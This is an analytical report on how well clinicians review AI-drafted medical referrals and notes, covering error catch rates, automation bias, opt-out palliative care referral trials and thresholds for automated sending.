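A referral form could take more or less time to review than a note. Many forms are shorter, but a clinician who checks a note has just heard the conversation, while a GP who checks our patient's referral may have to search thirty years of records. Leaving the forms until the end of the day could make checking them harder. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that clinicians may struggle to recall details missing from a note if they have seen several other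 patients since.

### Measured time and perceived burden

Clinicians often feel that AI drafts make their work easier even when the drafts save no measurable time. In a Stanford pilot, 162 clinicians had access to AI-drafted replies, and their read time, write time and time to act on a message did not change. Yet among the 73 who completed surveys before and after, average scores fell from 61.31 to 47.26 for task load and from 1.95 to 1.62 for work exhaustion, as Physician's Weekly reports. Fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys, and those who liked the drafts may have been more willing to answer.

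The improvement could still be real. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that a draft may reduce the mental effort of starting a reply, although they did not measure this. In another live pilot covered by Hu and colleagues, 72% of those surveyed thought the drafts could reduce mental load, but only 41% thought they could reduce time in the inbox.

Clinicians also differ in how much time they save. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein, 2026) found that most physicians believed a scribe had saved them time, but most of the actual savings went to physicians who had previously spent relatively long on documentation. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, some clinicians thought the editing was insignificant and others gave it as a reason not to use the scribe.

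A service choosing how to review referrals needs measurements of clinician time if it wants to know how many extra patients its doctors could see. A drop in perceived burden may help it keep staff, but doesn't by itself free time for more appointments.

### When approval becomes the bottleneck

A GP who writes referrals by hand can't produce more than she has time to write, and she considers each patient as she writes. Once software can draft a form in seconds, the limit becomes how many forms clinicians can approve.

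If a practice sets aside one hour a day for review and each form takes three minutes, its clinicians can approve 20 forms a day. If the software drafts 25 a day, five are left over each day, and after 20 working days 100 forms are waiting. A new form would then wait five working days. The NHS recommends attaching the letter to an urgent referral within one working day, so the practice would have to review urgent forms first, and routine patients would wait even longer.

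The number of drafts may also rise because drafting takes so little effort. Software that searches every record for possible referrals will suggest some that no GP would have considered. A few of these may be for patients the practice would otherwise have missed, but clinicians still have to spend time rejecting the rest, much like the New York drafts for messages that nobody meant to answer. A practice's total time on referrals could therefore rise even if each one takes less time.

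Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, argue that many poorly designed tools add to review time by making the reviewer move between several screens. Their editor puts everything on one page. A language model drafts a short report on how well a patient with a chronic disease is following treatment, and charts of the patient's data appear beside the sentences they support. The draft is meant to note any missing data. The doctor reads from top to bottom, corrects sentences in place and approves the report with one button. Coloured labels mark urgent cases, which helps the doctor decide what to read first but doesn't shorten the reading.

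On our patient's referral form, the same layout would put the entry "No" for weight loss beside the GP's note "down 6 kg since Christmas", so the reviewer could see the contradiction without opening another screen. The layout would help less with the warfarin entry if the source beside it was the outdated medicine list.

Zhang and colleagues did not time anyone using their design. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated the time and effort saved on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant no better or worse than writing the report themselves. The average was 4.79, and its difference from 5 could be due to chance. The physicians' individual averages ranged from 4.00 to 5.38. The researchers conclude from these ratings that review took about as long as writing by hand, which they say typically needs at least 15 minutes. They also did not test a version of the editor without the charts, so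 the study can't show whether the layout itself saved time.

The physicians changed only about 8.3% of the text, far below Burdick's threshold of 30%, and still reported saving no time. If their ratings are accurate, most of the work was checking the text, and a better draft would save little time. The researchers argue that doctors verify the whole report, however accurate the software is, because they remain responsible for it. They call this an "accountability paradox" but did not test whether responsibility was the reason.

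They propose selective checking as a remedy, with the software's confidence determining which parts the doctor must verify. This would save time by leaving some entries unchecked, so it needs confidence scores that identify the incorrect entries. An average score for a whole field, like those from the tests on synthetic bowel cancer referrals, can't show which entries are incorrect.

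## How many errors clinicians catch

The physicians who tried Zhang and colleagues' report editor changed about 8.3% of the text, but that figure doesn't show how many errors they found. They may have corrected every mistake, or reworded a few sentences and left the mistakes in. What matters for patients is the catch rate, which fits into a short formula:

residual error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate) + errors that reviewers introduce

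Every term except the catch rate is a share of all referrals, and the formula assumes that no referral has more than one consequential error. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, reviewers caught half of the 40 faulty ones, leaving 20. Suppose they also introduced errors into five correct ones. For example, the software might correctly enter apixaban for our 62-year-old patient from the hospital letter, and a GP might change it back to warfarin because the coded list still shows warfarin. These five errors would bring the number of faulty referrals to 25, or 2.5% of the total.

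Review does more harm than good if reviewers introduce more errors than they remove. That seems unlikely while 4% of forms are faulty. But if better software lowered that rate to 0.5%, reviewers who caught the same share of errors would remove only 2.5 per 1,000 referrals, and introducing three new ones would cancel the benefit.

### What an approval rate can hide

A service can easily count the referrals that clinicians approve unchanged, but a high approval rate can result from either good software or careless review. The table compares two invented practices with 1,000 referrals each.

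| | Practice A | Practice B |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals with a consequential error | 20 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 18% |
| Errors corrected | 18 | 18 |
| Referrals approved unchanged | 982 | 982 |
| Faulty referrals sent | 2 | 82 |

Both practices have an approval rate of 98.2%, but Practice B sends 41 times as many faulty referrals. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check a sample of approved referrals against the patients' records.

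Counting edits doesn't show how many errors clinicians catch. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) describe a pilot in which 31 Californian physicians used an AI scribe. Of the 960 notes with data on editing, the physicians left 14.9% unedited. In a separate assessment of 356 notes, they reported no problem with 68%, so many of their edits must have been matters of preference. The average share of words changed also ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time to detect a drop in vigilance. A rise might be a useful warning, but it could also mean that the software had improved.

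The same pilot shows that the error rate is hard to measure. The physicians found errors with a risk of serious harm in 5.3% of the notes they assessed, but they could report only the errors they noticed. If they noticed a third of such errors, the true rate would be about 16%. They probably noticed more than that, since the researchers had asked them to look for errors and they usually assessed the notes on the day of the visit.

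### Planted errors in AI-drafted replies

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors. Biro and colleagues did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The evidence is indirect because the drafts were replies to patients' messages, not referrals.

The study recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

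- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and caught about one third. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Medical Economics adds that five physicians noticed the ketoacidosis, which means 15 missed it. With at least 13 missing each of the other three errors, the average miss rate would be at least 67.5%, so one of the reported figures must be slightly off, though not by enough to matter.

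Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. Even so, 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

At a catch rate of one third, about 27 of the 40 faulty referrals in the earlier example would still go out. But four errors are too few to establish a general rate, and spotting a misspelt medicine is very different from recognising ketoacidosis. The physicians might also have taken more care with real patients, or less care at the end of a full clinic.

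### Dictated notes

Review looks far more effective in a study of dictated notes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes from two US health organisations. Software turned each doctor's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it.

| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total of such errors |
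|---|---|---|
| Software output | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

O'Kane and colleagues cite the fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as evidence that human review makes a meaningful difference, without mentioning the transcriptionists, who removed 427 of the 468 errors (91%). The doctors then removed 20 of the remaining 41 (49%). These are net figures, so any errors the reviewers introduced count against them. The doctors' 49% is the fairer comparison with the one third in Biro's simulation, and the gap between them is much smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

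The kind of error probably explains some of the remaining difference. Speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense, as in one note where the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated". Language models tend to make mistakes in fluent sentences that fit the context, such as sensible advice about a stomach virus for a child who doesn't have one.

The reviewers also had different access to the source. The transcriptionists worked from the recording, and the doctors were checking words they had dictated themselves, while Biro's physicians had to judge replies about invented patients. A GP who has just seen our patient is more like the doctors who dictated their notes, but a GP whose software found him by searching old records is more like Biro's physicians.

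The transcriptionists also had a different task. Their whole job was to correct text, whereas a doctor with a full inbox wants to answer the patient and move on. Reading time may matter too, but Zhou and colleagues measured only how long notes waited for a signature (a median of about 23 hours), not how long doctors spent reading them. They also defined significant errors fairly broadly, including mistakes that could affect billing or a lawsuit.

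### Missing facts and rare errors

O'Kane and colleagues explain that an omission is harder to spot than a false statement because the reader has to recognise what is absent. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, a doctor prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours "as needed". The software dropped "as needed", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it. The remaining text looked like a normal prescription. Similarly, a referral letter for our patient that didn't mention his weight would still make sense, and the GP would notice the gap only if she thought of his weight loss herself.

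The measurements only partly support this explanation. When the doctors in Zhou's study reviewed the transcriptionists' versions, missing words fell by 24% and words the software had misheard fell by 41%. But added words fell by only 18%, so additions were at least as hard to catch as omissions. Most of these errors were trivial, so the pattern might differ for facts that affect care.

Clinicians can also become less attentive when errors are rare. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their simulation became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, and that complacency grows as software becomes more reliable. In that simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty. A practice that reviews 20 forms a day, with errors in 0.5% of them, would see about one faulty form every ten working days. A GP with 100 forms waiting would have little reason to read slowly if nearly every form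 she had checked before was correct. Biro and colleagues also mention fatigue and workload as possible causes, but they didn't vary the error rate or queue length, so the size of these effects is unknown. Clinicians may catch a smaller share of errors in everyday work than in short experiments where errors are common.

Patients aren't necessarily worse off when reviewers pay less attention. If the software's error rate falls from 4% to 0.5%, and reviewers catch 10% of errors instead of 50% because they stop expecting mistakes, the share of outputs with an uncaught error still falls from 2% to 0.45%. But the reviewers now contribute very little, and a service that relies on them to notice when the software suddenly gets worse may find that they miss it.

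### How wrong advice affects clinicians' judgement

Automation bias can affect clinicians who are able to judge the case themselves. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate of this effect comes from a study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

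| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates how much the wrong suggestions reduced accuracy, because correct suggestions likely raised the scores in the middle column. The radiologists' accuracy with no suggestion would be a fairer baseline.

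*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, describes another study, a simulation with 223 health professionals, that did compare wrong advice with an unaided baseline. Incorrect AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable, though this presumably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often.

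The clinicians most easily misled by wrong advice may also gain the most from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less-experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. The less-experienced physicians gained markedly less when the suggestions were biased. The evidence is indirect because it concerns diagnosis, but a GP reviewing a referral to a bowel clinic is a generalist judging a specialist question. The specialist who triages the referral may be less likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

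Clinicians can also make too little use of good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) found signs of overreliance in a randomised simulation, but it also cites an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own. A GP who overrules a correct referral because they give the AI's advice too little weight adds to the errors that reviewers introduce.

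### Ways of presenting AI advice

The best argument for keeping clinicians involved is that they know things the record doesn't contain. Our patient may have told his GP that he won't have a colonoscopy until he has spoken to his daughter, or that he can't travel to the clinic the software chose. Jia and colleagues, who favour giving AI more autonomy, accept that current systems can't fully interpret this kind of clinical context.

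Shared CAIRE, a UK research project, examined how AI advice could support clinicians without displacing what they know. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report its results. In 53 mock consultations, 21 hospital clinicians met actors playing patients and decided whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section. The researchers had scripted the AI's outputs in advance. In some scenarios its recommendation agreed with clinical guidance, while in others it contradicted the guidance or oversimplified the case. The clinicians worked either without AI or with one of five kinds of support:

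- a recommendation alone
- relevant information, such as risk figures, with no recommendation
- information and a recommendation
- a decision that the AI had already agreed with the patient, for the clinician to sign off or reject
- a transcript of the AI's conversation with the patient, with a recommendation, before the clinician's own consultation.

The fourth kind most resembles approving a completed referral.

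Clinicians generally preferred information without a recommendation. They liked having risk figures, and several complained that the recommendations left out what mattered to the patient. One pointed out that the AI did not factor in a woman's trauma from her previous delivery, which the clinician considered important in choosing how she should give birth. The transcripts were less popular because clinicians had to search them for useful facts.

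A diabetes doctor who rejected an AI recommendation described feeling bewildered and less confident for the rest of the consultation. Another clinician worried that the AI could reinforce a decision that was already wrong. Removing the recommendation didn't always restore clinicians' independence. One doctor felt like "a vessel" for passing on facts in two consultations, including one in which the AI had offered only information.

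Clinicians' preferences don't show which display helps them catch the most errors. The physicians in Biro's study also liked their drafts. In Shared CAIRE, outside clinicians who reviewed the transcripts agreed with the outcome 73% of the time, but this figure combines all six arrangements, so it isn't a catch rate for any of them. Lawton and colleagues nevertheless recommend that AI tools for now provide information rather than recommendations, partly because clinicians expect to be held liable whatever the AI advises.

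For our patient's referral, an information-only display would show the GP his haemoglobin, his stool test, the note about his weight and the criteria for urgent referral, and leave her to choose the urgency. She would have no suggested answer to defer to, but she would have to do more of the work herself, and the software could still omit the note about his weight.

### Remedies for weak review

Links to sources should help clinicians catch errors, because automation bias increases as outputs become harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Several Shared CAIRE clinicians asked for references beside the figures. Zhang and colleagues' editor already places patients' data beside each sentence, but they measured how physicians rated the editor, not how many errors physicians caught with it. Links don't help with facts that the software left off the form,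 because those facts have no entry to link.

Written explanations of an AI's output are less promising. The same review reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in a wrong answer. A fluent explanation of why our patient's referral is routine might persuade the GP to stop checking.

*Flagged uncertainty* has been used in a simple form for years. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, she left question marks and a blank for the doctor to fill in. Zhou and colleagues found that 16 of the 217 signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. They don't report how many marks the doctors did fill in, so we can't calculate a failure rate, but the finding shows that doctors can miss or ignore even a very visible warning when they sign. Referral software could refuse to send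 a form until someone has resolved every flag, but some hurried reviewers would probably guess.

Another option, described by Jia and colleagues, is for the clinician to assess the case before seeing the AI's output, so the output can't influence the first judgement. They also cite a system by Leibig and colleagues that automatically reports scans it classifies as normal with high confidence. It leaves the rest to radiologists, who don't see its predictions but are warned if they miss a lesion it detected with high confidence. Sensitivity was 2.6% higher and specificity 1.0% higher than for unaided radiologists, but those figures combine the effects of the warnings and of automating the normal scans. For referrals, the GP could choose the urgency and then see a warning if the software's rating differed, though she would lose some of the convenience of a completed form.

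A second reader has the largest measured effect, judging by the transcriptionists' 91%. A trained member of staff could check each entry on our patient's form against the record before the GP sees the form, and would have a good chance of noticing that "No" for weight loss contradicts the GP's note. But Zhou's study had no comparison group and the transcriptionists were correcting speech errors, so a service would need to test whether the result applies to referral forms, and pay for the extra reader's time.

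*Planted test errors* use the method of Biro's simulation as a routine check. A practice mixes a few invented faulty referrals into the queue and counts how many its clinicians correct. This measures the catch rate directly, but small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 25 of 50 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 36% and 64%. The errors also need to resemble the software's real ones, including omissions, or the test will overstate the catch rate. Reviewers might be more alert if they know that some referrals are tests, but neither Biro's simulation nor Dratsch's measured this effect, because both planted errors only to see how many people would miss. In a live system, the software must also stop every invented referral from reaching a hospital, even if the GP approves it.

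## Referrals sent unless the clinician objects

Under opt-out sending, a clinician has to act only when she disagrees with a referral. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from a randomised trial of referrals to *palliative care*, which treats the symptoms and distress of serious illness and can be given alongside treatment of the disease. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which took place at 15 clinics of Tennessee Oncology, a network that treats an estimated 37% of the state's cancer patients.

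The goal of the trial was to reduce missed referrals. US guidelines recommend early palliative care for advanced cancer, but an oncologist has to identify the patient, raise a difficult subject and place the order. The software added up points from the patient's record. It did not use a language model or write letters.

### How the trial worked

Between November 2022 and December 2023, the researchers enrolled 562 patients with stage III or IV cancer of the lung or of parts of the digestive system other than the bowel. They randomly assigned whole clinics, because an oncologist with patients in both groups might have changed how she treated all of them. Eight clinics with 266 patients continued as usual, and seven clinics with 296 patients used opt-out sending.

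Each week went as follows:

1. On Sunday, the software scored patients who had appointments in the coming week. It gave one point for each of several conditions, such as heart failure or dementia, and one for being over 70 or under 40. Each emergency visit or hospital stay in the previous 12 weeks earned two points. Patients with stage III cancer needed two points to qualify, and those with stage IV needed one.
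2. A member of the research staff checked the chart of each patient who qualified.
3. The oncologist received a message in the record system's inbox, which named the patient and explained why he or she qualified. If she agreed, there was "no need to reply". To stop the referral she had to reply within 48 hours, and the message asked her to give a reason.
4. If she didn't object, a nurse telephoned the patient, explained palliative care from a script and offered an appointment.

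The threshold for stage IV was very low because most stage IV patients have distant spread of the cancer, which earned a point by itself.

### From 296 notices to 130 visits

| Stage | Patients | Share of the 296 |
|---|---|---|
| Software selected the patient and the chart check confirmed it | 296 | 100% |
| Clinician did not object | 265 | 89.5% |
| Patient agreed to a visit | 166 | 56.1% |
| Patient completed a visit within 12 weeks | 130 | 43.9% |

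In the clinics that continued as usual, 22 of 266 patients (8.3%) completed a visit. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 8.9 (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 14.6). This is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, about 5.3, because it compares odds. *BE-a-PAL*, an earlier conference abstract by Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2024), reported slightly different figures, 46.6% against 11.3%, which Healio's *AI-driven algorithm yields ‘practical, scalable framework’ to increase palliative care use* (2024) described as a "fourfold increase".

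Patients stopped about three times as many referrals as clinicians did. Clinicians objected to 31, and another 99 patients didn't agree to a visit when the nurse called. In the trial, a referral could go ahead if the clinician didn't reply, but only if the patient agreed.

The trial tested the default together with the software's patient selection and the nurse's explanations, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the default itself. A study in Milan suggests that giving oncologists more information may not be enough to increase referrals. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (Massa, Zecca and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital form that showed oncologists each patient's symptoms, prognosis and complexity but made no recommendation. Oncologists completed it at 83% of eligible visits, yet 21% of patients were referred within 24 weeks,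 compared with 20% before. The study wasn't randomised, and Milan started from a higher referral rate than Tennessee. A hospital trial listed by Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, should better separate the effect of the default from that of information, because it adds a default order to an alert that first gives only information.

The extra visits had less certain effects on patients' health. Among those who died during the trial, 6 of 92 (6.5%) in the opt-out clinics received chemotherapy or another systemic cancer drug in their last 14 days, compared with 14 of 87 (16.1%) in the other clinics. Doctors generally regard such late treatment as poor care. But only 20 patients in total received it, and the *P* value of .05 is borderline. Late enrolment in hospice didn't differ significantly between the groups. In an interview for AJMC's *Evaluating palliative care impact*,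 Parikh said this was largely because the trial was designed to measure referrals and had too few deaths to test end-of-life care.

Quality of life didn't change either. The groups differed by half a point on a 56-point scale after 24 weeks, which could be due to chance. This is weak evidence that the visits didn't help, because only about half of the patients who began the survey were still answering by then, and because the researchers chose patients differently in the two groups. In the opt-out clinics they surveyed only those who had completed a palliative care visit, while in the others they surveyed a random sample.

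### Why oncologists objected

In a supplement to the trial, Parikh and colleagues list 33 replies from clinicians who objected, but the clinicians stopped referrals for 31 patients. One reply appears under two headings.

| Reason | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Patient doing too well | 12 | No sign of disease after seven years on the same drug |
| Patient's circumstances | 7 | Patient angry and wife anxious, so a call might make things worse |
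| Too early | 7 | "no not yet" |
| Clinician wants to discuss it first | 5 | Will raise it at the next visit |
| Already receiving palliative care | 2 | Another organisation provides it at home |
| None given | 1 | "no" |

Many of these replies contain facts that the score left out. The score had no item for how well treatment had worked, so a patient in long remission could still qualify because of a stage recorded years earlier. A score built from diagnoses and hospital visits also would not show that a patient was angry. The patients whose referrals clinicians stopped had an average score of 2.90, close to the average of 3.05 for the others. This suggests that a higher threshold would not have removed the referrals clinicians disliked, although one group had only 31 patients, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

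Some of the objections may have been wrong. Some oncologists believe that palliative care is only for patients near death, and objecting that a referral was "too early" may reflect that belief, which was one of the barriers the trial was meant to overcome. Nobody independently assessed whether the 31 stopped referrals were unsuitable or the other 265 suitable, so the trial can't show what share of unsuitable referrals clinicians stop under an opt-out system.

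### The checks that people still made

A reviewer checked each patient's chart before the notice went out, so the 296 patients are those who passed this check. The reviewer confirmed the score and checked that the patient had not died, entered hospice, been assigned to the wrong clinic or already booked a palliative care visit. Without this step, a nurse might have called the family of a patient who had died to offer an appointment.

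The check also removed patients who qualified only because the software had recorded at least one risk factor that their chart showed to be absent. Fully automatic sending would have referred all of them to the nurse. The trial's flow diagram covers these exclusions, but the text doesn't discuss how many there were. Parikh told Healio only that the algorithms were "still inaccurate some percentage of the time". A service that wants to drop the check first needs to know how often such errors occur among its own patients, because the 10.5% objection rate in Tennessee applies to a list from which someone had already removed the inaccurate cases.

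Other services have found such checks important. *Building a presence*, a study of palliative care in six US health systems, reports that software at the larger sites tended to flag many patients who declined or whom staff judged unsuitable after reading their charts. The sites found the software helpful but not enough on its own.

The sample notice in the Tennessee supplement appears to contain an error. It lists a performance score of 2 as one reason that a man with stage III cancer qualifies. The score measures how far illness limits daily life, and the published scoring table gives a point only for scores above 2. The table may be the one that is wrong, and the man would have qualified anyway because of his age and lung disease. But an oncologist would have to know the scoring rules to notice the discrepancy.

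The nurse called mainly to offer the appointment, but the call also served as a check. One patient told her that he already saw a pain clinic, and a patient could also have said that he couldn't travel. If software sent our 62-year-old patient's referral directly to a bowel clinic, he would have no such conversation before the clinic received it. The clinic would also receive a detailed form that included his outdated warfarin entry, whereas the Tennessee nurse needed little more than a name and a reason to call.

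### What silence shows

An oncologist who didn't reply within 48 hours may have agreed, but she may also have been on leave, missed the notice among dozens of other messages, or decided replying wasn't worth the trouble. The trial reports no data on whether clinicians opened the notices.

The objection rate can't settle the question, because it combines two unknowns:

share of referrals stopped = share of notices read × share of those read that draw an objection

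The published figures don't show how many of the 296 notices clinicians read. If they read all of them, they objected to 10.5%. If they read only half, they objected to about 21% of those, and they would probably have objected to about 31 more if they had read the rest.

The 89% figure is a percentage of patients, although press reports and the conference abstract describe it as the percentage of clinicians who allowed referrals. One oncologist who never opened her inbox could therefore account for many of the apparent agreements. The 12 clinicians interviewed afterwards thought the criteria appropriate. This suggests that some of the silence was real agreement, but 12 interviews can't show how much.

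Winship Cancer Institute's *Algorithm-based approach improves access to palliative care* describes the arrangement as "maintaining physician discretion". Oncologists could still refuse a referral, but only if they saw the notice in time. Refusing also took more effort than agreeing because it required a reply and a reason. A clinician who reads the notice may accept a doubtful referral to avoid that effort, which would add to the effect of any automation bias.

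A clinician's silence is better evidence of agreement if she has opened the notice, so a service could record whether she did and hold the referral if she didn't. This would prevent referrals based on unread notices when a patient's oncologist is away, but those patients would again face the delays of prior review. The service could avoid some of the delay by passing unopened notices to a colleague. Clinicians can still open a notice without reading it carefully, just as they can approve a form without reading it carefully.

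The length of the window presents a similar conflict. A 48-hour window would often overrun the one working day allowed for our patient's urgent letter. A window of a few hours would meet that limit, but a GP with a full clinic might not see the notice before the window closed. Opt-out sending therefore seems better suited to referrals that can wait a few days. For palliative care, the service could wait until after the patient's next appointment, which would have given the five clinicians who wanted to discuss it first a chance to do so.

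### Default consultations in 11 hospitals

A much larger trial, led by Kate Courtright of the University of Pennsylvania and published in 2024, tested default palliative care consultations for inpatients aged 65 and over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. All 11 hospitals began with usual care and switched to default orders in a random sequence between 2016 and 2018. According to PAIR Center's *Randomized Evaluation of Default Access to Palliative Services (REDAPS)*, the trial enrolled 34,239 hospital stays, and the main analysis used the 24,065 that lasted at least 72 hours.

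Courtright explained on the GeriPal podcast that the record system created a consultation order at 2 pm on the patient's second day in hospital and held it for 24 hours. If the doctor in charge opened the patient's chart during that time, an alert showed the reason for the order and a way to cancel it. Her colleague Scott Halpern added that cancelling took no more effort than ordering a consultation normally would. Silence is somewhat better evidence of agreement here than in Tennessee, because the alert appeared while the doctor was working on that patient, but a hurried doctor could still dismiss it without reading it.

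The share of patients who had a consultation rose from 16.6% to 43.9%, and consultations happened about a day earlier. Hospital stays were no shorter overall, but the PAIR Center estimates that they were nearly 10% shorter for patients who had a consultation only because of the default. Nobody can identify those patients individually, so the estimate depends on further statistical assumptions. More patients went to hospice and more had do-not-resuscitate orders, but deaths in hospital did not increase.

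Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care*. Only 43.9% of patients had a consultation, so roughly 46% seem not to have seen the palliative care team even though no clinician cancelled their order. Some patients or families declined, and others may have gone home first. The teams also didn't have to see everyone, and Halpern told Smith that the researchers had never expected or wanted them to. Much of the selection therefore happened after the order, when the palliative care team decided whom to see.

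Interviews with 28 hospital doctors suggest that doctors may also leave a consultation order in place because they want help. The interviews asked about patients with advanced dementia, for whom cancellation rates were lowest. Limited time was a strong reason to accept a consultation, since it gave part of the work to somebody else. For some doctors, a lack of confidence in their own palliative care skills was another strong reason. An uncancelled order therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a specialist would think the patient needed the consultation.

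### What patients think of automatic referral

Researchers in Calgary, Canada, considered going further and letting a palliative care clinician telephone patients without asking the oncologist. In *Acceptability of automatic referrals to supportive and palliative care*, Ahmed, Simon and colleagues (2024) interviewed nine people with advanced lung cancer about the idea. The patients supported it, and several said they had needed help earlier than they got it. One had waited three weeks for news of test results before a social worker called.

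Their reservations were about the call itself. One patient would first want to know "how did you get my name", and suggested the caller present the call as part of the normal care plan. Another advised against using the word "palliative" in the first call. Some thought a newly diagnosed patient might be too overwhelmed to accept, and one recommended a gentle second call to those who refused. A group of patients, relatives and clinicians then used these comments to write a telephone script.

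The nine patients were all white, and none had yet seen a palliative care provider. Clinic staff excluded anyone they thought unsuitable to approach, such as people in crisis, who might have reacted worst to an unexpected call. None of the patients had been referred this way, so they were judging only the idea.

The Tennessee patients received real calls, and 99 of the 265 didn't agree to a visit. The supplement lists six of their reasons. Most of the six were that symptoms were under control, that the patient already had too many appointments or that the patient didn't want to burden the relatives who drove them. One patient wanted to talk to the oncologist first, because the oncologist hadn't mentioned palliative care. Because a call might alarm people, the nurse had a scripted answer for patients who asked whether the doctor had said something was wrong. The nurse would explain that the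 service was available to all the network's cancer patients.

These findings suggest that many patients will accept a referral their own doctor didn't start, if someone explains it and they can refuse. They don't show that patients who knew their doctor might never have read the notice would accept a referral sent because the doctor hadn't objected, and neither group of researchers reports asking about this.

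### Extra demand on the receiving service

An effective default sends more patients to another clinic. In Tennessee, the usual rate of 8.3% would have produced about 25 completed first visits among the 296 patients, so the 130 observed represent about 105 extra patients, in line with the researchers' estimate of roughly 100. The nurse's script told patients that a first meeting usually lasts about an hour, and those who attended typically had about three visits. That adds up to around 300 extra visits in just over a year, plus the nurse's calls to people who declined.

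The network's palliative care director made sure in advance that there was enough capacity, and the researchers balanced the two groups by clinic size partly to avoid overloading the service. The clinicians they interviewed still named staffing as a barrier. In a network with no palliative care staff in its clinics, the referrals might not lead to visits.

The hospitals in Courtright's trial didn't have to add staff. Some did, but Halpern told Smith that a new post might last only a year. The researchers had planned to include patients from the age of 45. After the palliative care teams saw in a pilot year how many people that would mean, the researchers raised the minimum age to 65. The automation criteria thus depended partly on how many patients the teams could see, as well as on who might benefit.

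With a fixed threshold, the number of referrals varies with the number of sick patients. *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, a protocol for a trial in US primary care, describes software that instead lists the 40 patients with the highest predicted need each week. Palliative care specialists decide which of them to refer, reading the chart if necessary. They can also reject a patient for 90 days, so that the same name doesn't return every week. The receiving specialty therefore reviews patients before they are referred. The weekly limit keeps demand within what the specialists can handle, but a patient ranked 41st has to wait for a later list.

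Overloading a bowel clinic would do more harm than overloading a palliative care team that can choose whom to see. If software sent referrals for every patient with mild anaemia unless a GP objected, our patient, with hidden blood in his stool, would compete with them for colonoscopy appointments. GPs who didn't read the notices would add to the queue without knowing it, and the clinic would have to triage more referrals to find the urgent cases.

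## Referrals sent or sorted without prior review

The oncologists in Tennessee could stop a referral before the nurse called the patient. Other services let software act before a clinician sees the case, though usually for only part of the caseload. In *selective automation*, the software scores each case, acts on those that meet the criteria for automation and passes the rest to a clinician.

### Thresholds

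Suppose our 62-year-old patient's referral reaches a hospital that works this way. The software reads the letter and gives each possible outcome a score from 0 to 1, and "urgent colonoscopy" scores 0.93. If the hospital has set its threshold at 0.90, the software sends the referral to the booking team without a specialist reading the letter first. With a threshold of 0.95, the same letter goes to a consultant. The hospital can also add conditions that don't depend on the score, such as sending every letter with a scanned attachment to a clinician.

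A stricter threshold should lead to fewer errors among automated referrals, but fewer referrals will qualify for automation. To choose a threshold, the hospital needs to know what share of referrals the software would handle alone at each setting, and what share of those it would get wrong. A single accuracy figure for all referrals doesn't provide either share.

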